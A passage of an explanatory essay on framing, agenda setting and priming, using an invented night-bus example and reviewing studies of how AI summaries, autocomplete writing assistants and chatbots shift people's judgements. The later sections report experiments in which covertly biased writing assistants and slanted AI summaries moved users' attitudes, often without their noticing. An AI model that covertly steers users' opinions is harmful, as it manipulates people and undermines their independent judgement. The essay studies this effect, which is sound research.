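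A fairer comparison would ensure that the puzzle and the story made the issue equally accessible. The researcher could measure response latencies after each, add puzzles until the latencies matched, and check again just before asking for the judgement. If the story still had a much larger effect on the judgement, a difference in accessibility could not explain it.

Testing whether accessibility is necessary requires a different experiment, in which a message makes an issue seem more important without making it more accessible. This is difficult because a message can hardly argue that crime matters without mentioning crime. But researchers can remove much of the difference in accessibility by asking all participants to think about the same list of national problems before answering.

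The Klan rally stories in Nelson and colleagues' experiments changed participants' tolerance without any measurable difference in accessibility. This suggests that when a message mentions both sides, it doesn't always need to raise accessibility to change judgements. But a consideration still has to come to mind to affect a judgement. The resident cannot use street noise in judging the bus if it never occurs to her, however important she would think it.

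### People with little time or motivation

Accessibility may still have the most effect on people who don't stop to assess what comes to mind. McCombs and Stroud quote Toshio Takeshita's suggestion that there may be two types of agenda setting, a deliberate type involving active inference and an automatic "pseudo" type explained by accessibility. An experiment that gives people time to consider their answers may mainly detect the deliberate type.

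Critics of the accessibility account sometimes cite findings about the need for orientation, which is high when people are uncertain about a topic and find news about it relevant. In a study of voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, during the 1972 presidential campaign, the correlation between the issues the media emphasised and those voters thought important was 0.68 among voters with a high need for orientation and 0.29 among those with a low need. If agenda setting mainly affected inattentive people, one might expect the correlation to be higher among voters with a low need.

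However, voters who want guidance also tend to follow the news more, which would make the issues it covers more accessible to them. The original findings supported this sequence, in which need for orientation leads to news exposure, which leads to agenda setting. The correlation among less interested voters was lower but not zero, so the automatic type may have influenced them somewhat.

Some influences on opinion may work mainly through accessibility. Ottati and colleagues list terrorism among the concepts that can influence political attitudes when brought to mind, and response-time evidence suggests that accessibility at least partly explains the effect of racial cues in campaign advertisements. But a reminder of terrorism can also frighten people or lead them to think an attack is likely, so it conveys more than a word puzzle does.

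In the most direct test, half the participants would do a puzzle about crime and half a puzzle about an unrelated topic, and half of each group would then have to judge quickly how important crime is. If hurried people use whatever is accessible, the crime puzzle should make crime seem more important to them but have little effect on participants who had more time. To rule out a small effect, the experiment would need far more participants than a typical laboratory study.

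## Do frames change the weight of considerations, or what people believe?

Accessibility and inferred importance are rival explanations of the same supposed effect, that emphasizing a consideration makes it count for more in people's judgements. Some political scientists doubt that most studies have found this effect. They suspect that people changed their beliefs about the issue, and that researchers mistook this for a change in how much weight considerations carried.

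### Learning a party's position and adopting it

Campaign studies of media priming typically find that once an issue becomes prominent, voters' opinions on it match their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argues that this happens because news about the issue teaches some voters where the parties stand, and those voters then often adopt their own party's position. On this account, their opinions move towards their votes, rather than the issue gaining weight in how they vote.

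Suppose 200 residents vote in a council election. The Red party supports the night bus and the Blue party opposes it, but before the campaign, residents' opinions of the bus are unrelated to their votes. The bus then dominates the local news, and a researcher interviews the same residents again.

| Before the campaign | Residents | Afterwards, if the news primed the issue | Afterwards, if voters adopted their party's position |
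|---|---|---|---|
| For the bus, vote Red | 50 | No change | No change |
| For the bus, vote Blue | 50 | 20 switch to Red | 20 turn against the bus |
| Against the bus, vote Red | 50 | 20 switch to Blue | 20 come to favour the bus |
| Against the bus, vote Blue | 50 | No change | No change |

Either way, 70 of the 100 residents who now favour the bus vote Red, compared with 30 of the 100 who now oppose it. The correlation between opinion and vote has risen from 0 to 0.4. A researcher who interviewed different samples before and after the campaign could not tell which process had caused the increase.

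A researcher can tell whether the news primed the issue or voters adopted their party's position by interviewing the same people before and after the campaign and grouping them by their original opinion. If the news primed the issue, the share of the bus's original supporters who vote Red rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If voters adopted their party's position, it stays at 50 per cent.

Lenz used repeated interviews of this kind to reanalyse four cases that earlier researchers had attributed to priming, and found little evidence of priming in them. One case was the 2000 American presidential election, in which George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market.

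Learning can also produce the priming pattern without any change in weight. A resident may always have been ready to vote for whichever party promised a night bus, but not known which one did. When she learns from the news that it is Red, she switches to Red. Researchers therefore need to ask at each interview whether voters know the parties' positions. Priming should affect people who knew them all along, whereas this kind of learning can affect only people who have just found out.

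Lenz illustrated the role of knowledge with a poll during the 2012 election, described in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. Among respondents who thought abortion should always be legal, 74 per cent approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14 per cent of those who thought it should never be legal. Such patterns appeared only among the roughly 60 per cent of respondents who knew that Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice than Mitt Romney and the Republicans.

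He argues that a gap this large between unrelated issues can arise only if people bend their opinions to fit their votes. That claim is too strong. People who know the parties' positions tend to follow politics closely, and they may have chosen a party because it already matched their views on several issues. A single poll cannot show whether the opinions or the choice of party came first, and Lenz relied on repeated interviews for his book *Follow the Leader*.

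Field experiments provide better evidence that people adopt politicians' positions. In *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, Kuipers describes two studies that tested whether voters are persuaded by a politician's reasons or simply defer to the politician. David Broockman and Daniel Butler, who ran the studies with state legislators, reported that constituents often adopted their legislator's position even when given little justification for it. This confirms that the second step in Lenz's account can happen, but not that it explains any particular case of apparent priming.

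Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, objects that Lenz's analyses largely excluded people who, in at least one interview, did not report voting or planning to vote for a major party. These people matter because voters without a party have no party line to adopt and their votes can still be influenced. When Matthews included them, he found clear evidence of issue priming across six national elections. Lenz's conclusion may therefore hold for committed partisans but not for undecided voters.

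Careless answers also make priming harder to detect with repeated interviews, because measurement error makes the effect look smaller. If one in five residents had given the wrong answer about the bus at the first interview, the researcher would find that 62 per cent of its apparent supporters later voted Red, instead of 70 per cent.

### When approval of the president comes first

Lenz's account is about policy positions, so it applies less easily to the New Haven experiments, in which viewers rated how well President Carter had handled defence. Viewers could not answer that by adopting their party's policy, but they could have relied on their general opinion of Carter. After a week of stories about weak defences, a viewer who liked him might blame Congress, while a viewer who disliked him might blame Carter. Their ratings of his defence record would then match their overall ratings of him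 more closely, even though defence influenced the overall ratings no more than before.

Political scientists call this projection, and a correlation between the two ratings cannot rule it out. *Priming Under Fire* (Hart and Middleton, 2014) tested projection and media priming together in a survey experiment. It concluded that approval on the issue influenced overall approval, as the priming account requires, and not the reverse. This supports the original interpretation of the New Haven results but leaves open whether the issue gained influence through accessibility or inferred importance.

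Takens, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues (2015), in *Party leaders in the media and voting behavior*, looked for priming in the 2010 Dutch election campaign by analysing coverage and interviewing a panel of voters in 11 waves. Voters exposed to more coverage centred on party leaders gave more weight to their opinions of the leaders, and less to their opinions of the parties and their agreement with the parties on issues. The result held when the researchers controlled for learning and projection.

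Opinions of leaders may be a favourable case for priming, because many voters already know the leaders and have opinions of them, whereas they have more to learn about a technical policy. The voters also chose their own news, so those who saw more coverage of leaders may have differed from other voters in ways the researchers did not measure.

### Firm predispositions and loose opinions

These findings conflict less if the outcome depends on how settled an opinion is. Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argues that new information usually primes crystallised (firmly held) attitudes, such as partisanship and basic values. When attention turns to a less crystallised opinion, such as a view on a particular policy, people tend to change that opinion to fit what they already believe. Tesler supports this with a review of earlier priming research and five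 new cases.

In the weighted-sum model, the evaluation in a firmly held attitude hardly changes, so a campaign can change little except the attitude's weight. A loosely held opinion can change more easily than the vote it is supposed to explain. This could explain why Lenz found so little priming of policy opinions, while other researchers found that racial cues in advertisements strengthened the link between racial attitudes and candidate preference.

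The proposal would be circular if researchers classed an attitude as crystallised because it had not changed during the campaign. They need to measure its stability beforehand, such as by asking the same people the same question several times, and then predict whether a later burst of news will prime it or change it. Even a successful prediction would not be evidence for inferred importance over accessibility.

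### Importance and content in framing experiments

In 1999, Thomas Nelson and Zoe Oxley reported two framing experiments, on a land-development dispute and on welfare reform, in which they measured the content of people's beliefs separately from their importance. For example, a question about content might ask how much a development would harm wildlife, while a question about importance might ask how much that harm matters. In *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, Slothuus (2008) counts their study among several that support the view that frames change the importance of beliefs, but notes that these studies did not rule out a change in content.

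Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Nelson and Willey argued in 2001 that a message supplying new information is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, and they preferred to reserve "framing" for messages that reinterpret information people already have. Under that definition, a finding that a message changed beliefs can never count as a finding about framing.

Slothuus replies that the same message can do both. A story about the threat to public order at a Ku Klux Klan rally may lead one reader to give more weight to a worry she already had, and give another reader a new one. In the night-bus example, the passage about late crowds introduced a new consideration to the resident, but would only remind a neighbour who already hears the crowds every weekend. Slothuus therefore defines a frame by the message's content, and treats how it affects opinion as a question for research.

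In his dual-process model, frames can change importance, content, or both. Content change covers both learning and belief change. He left accessibility out because, by his account, the framing researchers who had tested it as a mediator, including Nelson and Willey, and Claes de Vreese in 2004, had failed to support it.

Slothuus tested the model in an experiment on attitudes to social welfare. The effect of the frames depended on the strength of people's political values and on their political awareness, by which he means how much attention they paid to politics and how well they understood it.

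| Group | Did the frames change opinion? | Through importance? | Through content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least politically aware | No | – | – |
| Moderately aware | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most aware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak political values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong political values | No | – | – |

John Zaller's theory can explain the results for content. It holds that a message adds a consideration only if people take it in and accept it. People who follow politics take in more messages but also resist more of them, so a message can change moderately aware people the most. If people with low, moderate and high awareness have a 20, 60 and 90 per cent chance of taking in a message, and a 90, 60 and 20 per cent chance of accepting it once they have taken it in, then it adds a consideration for 18, 36 and 18 per cent of them.

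Changing the importance of considerations works differently, because a person can't give more weight to a consideration she doesn't have. The most aware people have the most considerations, so a frame can change how they rank them even if it contains no new information, but the least aware may have too few to rank.

The results for the most aware participants are the best evidence here that emphasis can affect opinion without changing beliefs. However, people's awareness and values were not randomly assigned, and neither were the mediators, which Slothuus only measured. Dividing the participants into groups also leaves fewer people in each, so a route that seems absent in one group may only be too weak to detect.

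### How large are framing effects?

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic experiments that exposed people to competing frames.

By a common convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth. If residents' judgements of the night bus have a standard deviation of 2 points, a medium effect would move the average by 1 point and a small one by 0.4. These are rough benchmarks, not estimates from the meta-analysis. We can infer little about the cause of the effects from their average size, because many frames supply facts and arguments along with emphasis.

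Belief change would also produce weaker effects under competition, so those weaker effects do not identify the mechanism either. Suppose the resident reads one article saying that the stops are dark and another saying that the bus will save her 20 minutes. Her evaluation of safety falls from −2 to −4, and her evaluation of convenience rises from +3 to +5. With equal weights, her judgement stays at +0.5.

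Asking about her beliefs, however, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the articles changed only weights, competition should restore her judgement and leave her evaluations at −2 and +3. If they changed her beliefs, both evaluations will have moved even though her judgement has not. Researchers who record only final judgements under competition may therefore conclude that the frames had no effect, even when readers learned a good deal from both.

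People can also resist a frame for reasons that have little to do with how much space each side receives. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel et al., 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by reinforcing their existing partisan attachments, whichever side the message favoured. If a frame worked simply by giving its own considerations more weight, people on both sides should have moved towards the position it favoured.

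### Holding the information constant

The usual experiment compares two articles that differ in both emphasis and information. In the working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus separate the two effects and conclude that information, rather than emphasis, changes opinions.

Researchers can separate changes in weight from changes in belief by varying emphasis and information independently. In this invented example, a summary leads with either safety or convenience, and either includes or omits the fact that half the stops have no working lights. Leading with safety raises the weight the resident gives it from 0.5 to 0.6, while including the fact about lighting lowers the resident's evaluation of safety from −2 to −4.

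| | Without the fact about lighting | With the fact about lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Leads with convenience | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leads with safety | 0.0 | −1.2 |

An ordinary framing experiment might compare only the convenience-first summary without the fact and the safety-first summary with it. The researcher would find a difference of 1.7 points and attribute all of it to framing. But emphasis alone lowers the judgement by 0.5, and the fact alone lowers it by 1.0. The remaining 0.2 arises because extra weight on safety lowers the judgement more once the resident knows the stops are dark. Studies of chatbots face the same problem of separating the effect of emphasis from the effect of new information.

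To isolate the effect of emphasis, researchers should give everyone the same facts and vary only their order, prominence or repetition. They should also keep the source, the tone and any sign of a party's position the same. For example, if only the summary that puts safety first mentions that the Blue party opposes the bus, Blue voters may follow their party without considering safety.

Both groups must also be judging the same thing, which researchers cannot assume. Americans have long been more favourable to "assistance to the poor" than to "welfare". Gregory Huber and Celia Paris showed in 2013 that people associate the two labels with different programmes, so some of the difference may reflect what people think the question is about rather than the connotations of the words.

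Testing several influences separately within one project also helps. In *Updating in Parallel under Threat*, Georgarakis used four survey experiments with 9,110 Americans to test how factual information, party cues, emotions, framing and reminders of past events affect opinions about threats such as terrorism, pandemics and climate change. Opinions generally shifted slightly in the direction of the information.

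Researchers can learn more about the mechanism by asking about related topics. If a summary of the bus plan makes safety more accessible in general, it should also affect the resident's opinion of a new pedestrian underpass if they ask her about it soon afterwards. If the summary only gives her a new belief about lighting at bus stops, her opinion of the underpass should change little. An effect limited to the bus plan is weaker evidence against inferred importance than against accessibility, because she may have concluded only that safety is the main issue for the bus.

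People given the same facts may still form different beliefs. Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing effects can be a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. A resident who reads about safety first may suspect that the stops are more dangerous than described in the summary. The researcher therefore has to ask people both how dangerous they think the stops are and how much that danger matters to them. If emphasis changes their judgement of the bus but not their beliefs about it, the researcher has good reason to think that the emphasis changed how much weight they gave to safety.

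## How do AI summaries and writing suggestions shift judgements?

People read AI summaries above search results and product reviews, and they use writing tools that suggest how to finish a sentence. Neither involves a dialogue. Researchers can study summaries much like news stories, because everyone in a group can read the same text. Writing suggestions are harder to study because they depend partly on what the user has already typed.

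### Do summaries change the emphasis of their sources?

A summary leaves out most of its source, so it almost inevitably changes the emphasis. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. A summary's label differed from its source's in about 22 per cent of cases, which the researchers counted as changes of framing. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and few were between positive and negative.

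The researchers also tested whether summaries favoured the opening of a text. They split each source into thirds and used a program to score how similar in meaning each summary was to the first and middle thirds, with 1 as the highest score. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third. About 6 per cent of summaries met this threshold.

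Both measures are crude. In one review, a customer praises a tablet's apps and customisation but returns it because it has too little storage. The summary mentions the praise and ends with the return. The label changed from neutral to negative, although a reader who wants to know what the customer decided might find the summary accurate. Many texts also begin with their main point, so a good summary of them should resemble the opening.

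The percentages are a poor guide to current products because all four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini) are now old. Results also varied considerably between models, with Phi-3-mini changing the label for 34.5 per cent of Amazon reviews and the others for 14.5 to 16 per cent. Correcting one imbalance could worsen another. When the researchers had a Llama model summarise each third of a review separately and joined the results, the summaries covered the reviews better overall, but the share of summaries favouring the opening rose from 7 to 15 per cent.

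Alessa and colleagues did not test how the summaries affected readers. A more recent study of social media by Jarod Govers and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found that AI summaries led users to think that polarised discussions were balanced. These users formed a false belief about what other people thought, which is different from giving a consideration too much weight.

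### Summaries of search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came close to varying emphasis while holding information constant. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word AI summary that drew on the same results but stressed either the benefits or the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

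Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, said how likely they were to use it, and gave their opinion of a policy to restrict it. The table shows how far each summary moved the average answer towards its own side, compared with the control group.

| Answer | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
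| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The effects on attitude were about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by convention but large for 100 words that repeat what is elsewhere on the page.

The summaries may still have taught people something. The typical participant finished the study in about four and a half minutes, so many probably skimmed the results. Someone who overlooked the result about bacteria in raw milk could have learned of the risk from the summary. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent on the page with and without a summary, so longer reading is unlikely to explain the effect. However, page times don't show which parts people read.

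The researchers suggest that people used the summary as a mental shortcut, but they measured no mediator. They measured two possible moderators (variables that change the size of an effect), one of which was familiarity with the topic. The summary of benefits had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic, as we would expect if people were learning from the summary. Familiarity made no clear difference to how the summary of harms affected attitudes.

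The other was general trust in AI. Trust strengthened the benefits summary's effect on attitudes and the harms summary's effect on intentions and policy support. We would expect this if readers inferred importance from the summaries, but also if they learned from them or changed their beliefs, since both also depend on trust. Participants also reported their trust after seeing the page, so some may have said they trusted AI because they had just agreed with it. Druckman avoided this problem in his work on news sources by asking a separate group.

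### Why a place at the top matters

A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than the same summary in the middle. Judging from the figures, the average attitudes of people who read about benefits and those who read about harms were about 0.97 points apart with the summary at the top and about 0.57 with it in the middle. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

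Accessibility can explain this because people pay more attention to the top of a page. They are more likely to read a summary there, and to read it before they tire or lose interest, so its points should come to mind more easily afterwards. Inferred importance could also explain it. People know that search engines try to put the best results first, so they may take the summary's position as a sign that it contains what matters most. Or more people may have read the summary when it was at the top and learned from it.

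Xu and colleagues report two further results that bear on whether placement works through accessibility or inferred importance. If readers treat position as a signal of importance, it should have a larger effect on those who trust AI. There was a weak sign of this for the summary of benefits (p = 0.08) but none for the summary of harms (p = 0.92), even though placement had the clearer effect for harms. Participants also found the summary no more useful or trustworthy at the top than in the middle. This counts slightly against inferred importance, since readers who took the position as a recommendation might think better of the summary. But they could also conclude that harms are the main issue without forming any opinion of the summary.

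Ordinary search results that favour one side can shift opinions too, and the same ambiguity affects them. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, people searched for information on whether sexual orientation is innate or chosen. The number who held the view their results favoured rose from 135 to 159.

Researchers could tell half the participants that a computer had chosen the summary's position at random, so that they would not take the position as a sign of importance. To equalise attention, they could show everyone the summary alone for 30 seconds before displaying the full page, with the summary at the top or in the middle. If position still affected judgements, extra attention to the summary would be unlikely to explain the effect.

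### Summaries of product reviews

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported an experiment on the AI summaries that Amazon shows above customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

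The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its verdicts. For example, one version called the camera's autofocus fast and the other called it slow. Both versions mentioned the same features in the same order. In the weighted-sum model, reversing the verdicts changes the evaluation of each consideration but not the emphasis, so the experiment mainly tests belief change.

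On average, the summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points in the direction each summary leaned. The regression gives the following shifts for someone with an average previous rating.

| When people read the summary | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| After the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, as negative reviews often do. This may be partly because people who already liked a product from the seller's description had little room left on the scale to rate it higher.

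Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring, in which people form a judgement from the first source and then adjust it too little. But someone who has read four reviews has good reason to be influenced less by a summary of reviews, since she already has much of the information. The reviews had about the same influence whether participants read them before or after the summary. They contained details that the summaries lacked, such as a camera shutter that jammed during a paid photoshoot, so they could still add information after a summary. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews.

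Participants underrated the influence of the summaries. After each product, they ranked the sources by helpfulness. In 28 per cent of cases, they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5 per cent of cases. Helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, though, since a summary may put a shopper off a product even if she thinks it told her little.

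Many participants were also sceptical of AI, and one wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Inferred importance would be a poor explanation if a distrusted source influenced people as much as a trusted one. But this experiment measured no mediator and did not directly measure trust in the summaries. Both versions also stressed the same features, so it could not show whether stressing a feature makes it seem important.

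### Biased autocomplete

Writing assistants influence people as they write their own text. Even when it isn't told to take a side, a model may raise some points more often than others. *IssueBench* (2025), a test built from millions of realistic writing requests, found consistent biases in how leading models of the time wrote about political issues.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a biased writing assistant could change its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant secretly instructed to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word. The model tended to follow the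 writer's own view unless the researchers repeated the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, so ordinary autocomplete may push people less strongly in one direction than this assistant did.

In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it and more likely to report the same opinion afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues also asked about particular effects of social media, such as addiction and false information. The answers could reveal a change in belief, but their opinion survey had no questions about how much each effect mattered. They also asked whether the assistant seemed expert and balanced, which bears on trust, but none of these questions measures accessibility.

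Sterling Williams-Ceci and a team that included Jakesch followed this with *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote unaided. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of the group with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of the group that simply wrote unaided.

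In the second experiment, 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to measure how much each person's views changed. Participants with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's views did not change.

The suggestions contained arguments as well as emphasis. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", which the assistant continued by suggesting that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who had never considered this constitutional objection could learn it from the suggestion, whatever they thought of the assistant.

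About 30 per cent of the people who received suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet their attitudes shifted too. Comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing whole groups, because they chose whether to accept suggestions. However, if they rejected suggestions because they disagreed with them, the comparison would understate the effect.

The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes a study that is closer to a test of emphasis. Participants wrote about job candidates named Jennifer and John with the help of an AI assistant. When its suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth, participants offered Jennifer a significantly lower salary than John. When the suggestions stressed analytical ability and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. The researchers believe the suggestions worked by changing the words people used,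 not by persuading them. But those suggestions also made Jennifer seem more competent, so the gap may have shrunk because participants' beliefs about her changed.

### How suggestions redirect a writer's thinking

In Linda Flower and John Hayes's influential model of writing, a writer searches her memory for ideas, puts them into words and then evaluates the result. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) argue that autocomplete changes this order. A suggestion arrives before the writer has finished searching, so she stops to decide whether she agrees with it. If she agrees, she often develops that idea and never returns to the one she was looking for.

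This account is based on interviews with 19 people, who watched replays of their own writing sessions and explained what they had been thinking, and on records of 1,291 sessions. All the participants had written about social media with a biased assistant. A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if it had come up in the assistant's suggestions, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything.

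Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's influence to agenda setting. The comparison fits in one respect, because a suggestion changes which considerations the writer has in mind. In the night-bus example, suppose a resident starts a letter to the council and would normally think next of convenience. The assistant suggests a clause about dark stops, and she writes the next three sentences about safety. By the end of the letter, safety is fresh in her memory and she may not have considered convenience at all.

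The session records cannot establish how much of this the suggestions caused, because an assistant continues what the writer has begun. Someone already about to discuss mental health may therefore receive a suggestion about it. The interviews also depend on people's ability to reconstruct their thoughts, although the replays helped. Both kinds of evidence show which topics people thought and wrote about, a step between suggestion and opinion, but they do not measure how accessible those topics were afterwards or how important the writer judged them to be.

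### Self-persuasion

People can also persuade themselves by writing. Psychologists have long known that getting people to argue for a position can move them towards it. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan, and said that her team had not designed the experiments to decide between them.

| Explanation | What happens to the writer | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
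| Cognitive dissonance | She feels uneasy that her essay and her opinion conflict, and changes her opinion to fit | Being able to blame the assistant for what she wrote |
| Self-perception | She is unsure of her opinion and infers it from what she wrote | A firm opinion beforehand, or a belief that the words were not really hers |
| Biased scanning | She searches her memory for arguments on one side, and these then come to mind more easily | Having to think of arguments on the other side as well |

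Biased scanning is an accessibility explanation, but it requires the writer to search for arguments herself rather than just be exposed to them, and she may find some that the assistant never mentioned. She doesn't have to treat the suggestions as a sign of importance. In dissonance and self-perception, by contrast, her overall opinion changes first, and she may then change her view of particular considerations to match.

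The list of arguments influenced people less than the writing suggestions did, although both came from the same assistant. If people had changed their minds only because they learned new arguments, the list should have worked about as well, provided they read it equally carefully. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the suggestions' influence came from people working biased views into their own writing.

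That is the most likely explanation, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The suggestions appeared where people were looking and kept coming until the essay was finished. The list was easier to skim, and people read it before they began writing. More attention, more repetition and a shorter delay should all increase accessibility, even without self-persuasion. Researchers could isolate self-persuasion by showing suggestions at the same moments to people who are reading someone else's essay as it appears on the screen.

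They would also need to measure the steps in between. Before the survey, they could time how quickly people respond to words about each side of the issue, and ask how important the main arguments are. Research on AI text has used reaction times, but for other purposes. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), for example, uses them to study whether people respond differently to statements about men and women when they learn that an AI system may have written them. Half of the statements came from Google's autocomplete.

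### Do failed warnings count against inferred importance?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. This looks like evidence against inferred importance, because someone who knows an assistant is biased has less reason to treat its emphasis as a sign of what matters.

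But the warning could have this effect only if it lowered people's trust in the assistant. Most participants in the two experiments did not notice the bias, and Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". If people still thought so after reading the warning, they could reasonably continue to infer importance from the suggestions. People's failure to notice the bias therefore does not show that it influenced them passively.

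Suppose inferred importance causes the entire half-point shift, and only people who consider the assistant balanced make the inference. If a warning reduces the share of people who consider it balanced from 75 to 65 per cent, the shift should fall from 0.50 to about 0.43 points. The experiment would probably miss a change that small, because with 275 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.10. If the warning convinced everyone that the assistant was biased, the shift should disappear, and the experiment would almost certainly detect that.

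The content of the warning also matters. The researchers describe it as a warning about bias, Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American mentions a warning about misinformation. Someone who expects mistakes may check the facts but still assume that the assistant raises the most important points. To test inferred importance, a warning has to undermine gatekeeping trust, the belief that a source selects topics by their importance. For example, it could say that the assistant was told to leave out every argument on one side.

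If such a warning lowered trust but attitudes shifted as much as before, inferred importance could not explain much of the effect. Accessibility still could, since a warning does not stop people from thinking about an argument they have just read. Self-persuasion could too, because by then the argument is partly the writer's own. Learning could also explain it, since a writer can judge an argument for herself if she knows the relevant facts. For example, the Eighth Amendment bans cruel and unusual punishment whether or not the assistant is biased.

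Telling people about the assistant's bias after they have finished writing is a weaker test. People can keep a conclusion after losing their original reason for it, especially if they have since found other reasons. The writer who decided that constitutional rights were the main issue may have spent a paragraph explaining why. Learning that the assistant was biased gives her no reason to doubt her explanation, and if she doesn't think the assistant influenced her, she will see nothing to correct.

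Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside the suggestions. Even if they did, that would not show why, because a warning there could make people trust the suggestion less or make them stop and return to their own train of thought. Researchers could compare the warning with a neutral message that interrupts the writer just as often but doesn't mention bias. If both messages reduced the shift in judgement equally, the interruption would be the likely reason.

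## Do people treat a chatbot's emphasis as a sign of importance?

A user can learn what matters from a chatbot's emphasis only if she thinks the chatbot knows the subject and selects its points by importance. News audiences can assume the same of editors, but this is harder to assume in a conversation, because the user usually picks the topic herself.

### Who chose the topic?

Suppose the resident again thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that safety is the main issue in the night-bus plan. She asks a chatbot a question, and its answer dwells on safety. By the same Bayesian calculation as for the summary, her conclusion should depend on what she asked.

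| Her question | Chance of dwelling on safety if it is the main issue | Chance if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the night bus safe? | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| What should I know about the night bus? | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| When does the night bus run? | 20% | 4% | 77% |

If a user asks about safety, the chatbot's focus on safety is no evidence that it matters, because the question determined the topic. When the question is open, the chatbot chooses what to emphasise, and its answer is as informative about what matters as a carefully written summary. The strongest sign of importance is a point the user did not ask for, such as a warning about dark stops in an answer about timetables.

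Users may set the topic, but most leave the order, length and layout of the answer to the chatbot. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to gather information from ChatGPT for an imagined discussion with neighbours about a topic such as immigration or highway repairs. In the 747 conversations they could analyse, 179 people (24 per cent) used at least one recognised prompting technique, such as giving background or asking for references. (The paper's figure of 19.1 per cent is a share of all 937 participants.) Only 9 per cent specified the length or style of an answer.

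ChatGPT's replies contained an average of about seven bullet points and eleven passages in bold. With so much in bold, any one bold phrase is weak evidence that its point matters. Xue and colleagues included the amount of formatting as a possible predictor of people's attitudes after the chat, but they report a link only for language complexity. However, a count of headings and bold phrases does not record which points were highlighted, so it cannot show whether people gave those points more weight.

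A user may also think the chatbot has tailored its answer to her. If the resident has told it that she hates walking home in the dark, its focus on safety may reflect her worry more than the plan. She could still conclude that safety matters for her own decision, but not that it is the main issue for the city. Researchers would have to ask about both kinds of importance.

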